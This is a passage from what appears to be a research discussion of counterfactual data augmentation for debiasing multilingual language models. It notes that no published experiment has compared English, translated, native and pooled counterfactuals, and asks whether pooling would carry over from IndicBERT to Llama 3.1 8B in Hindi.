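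It is also unclear which kind of counterfactual works best, since no published experiment appears to have trained the same generative model on English, translated, native-text and pooled counterfactuals and compared the results. Peng and colleagues debiased Aya Expanse in four languages, but with projection methods. Pooling gave its best results in IndicBERT, but Llama 3.1 8B has more than 600 times as many parameters and was trained on a very different mix of languages. It is unknown whether pooling would help Llama in Hindi, or whether the model would still answer in Hindi afterwards.
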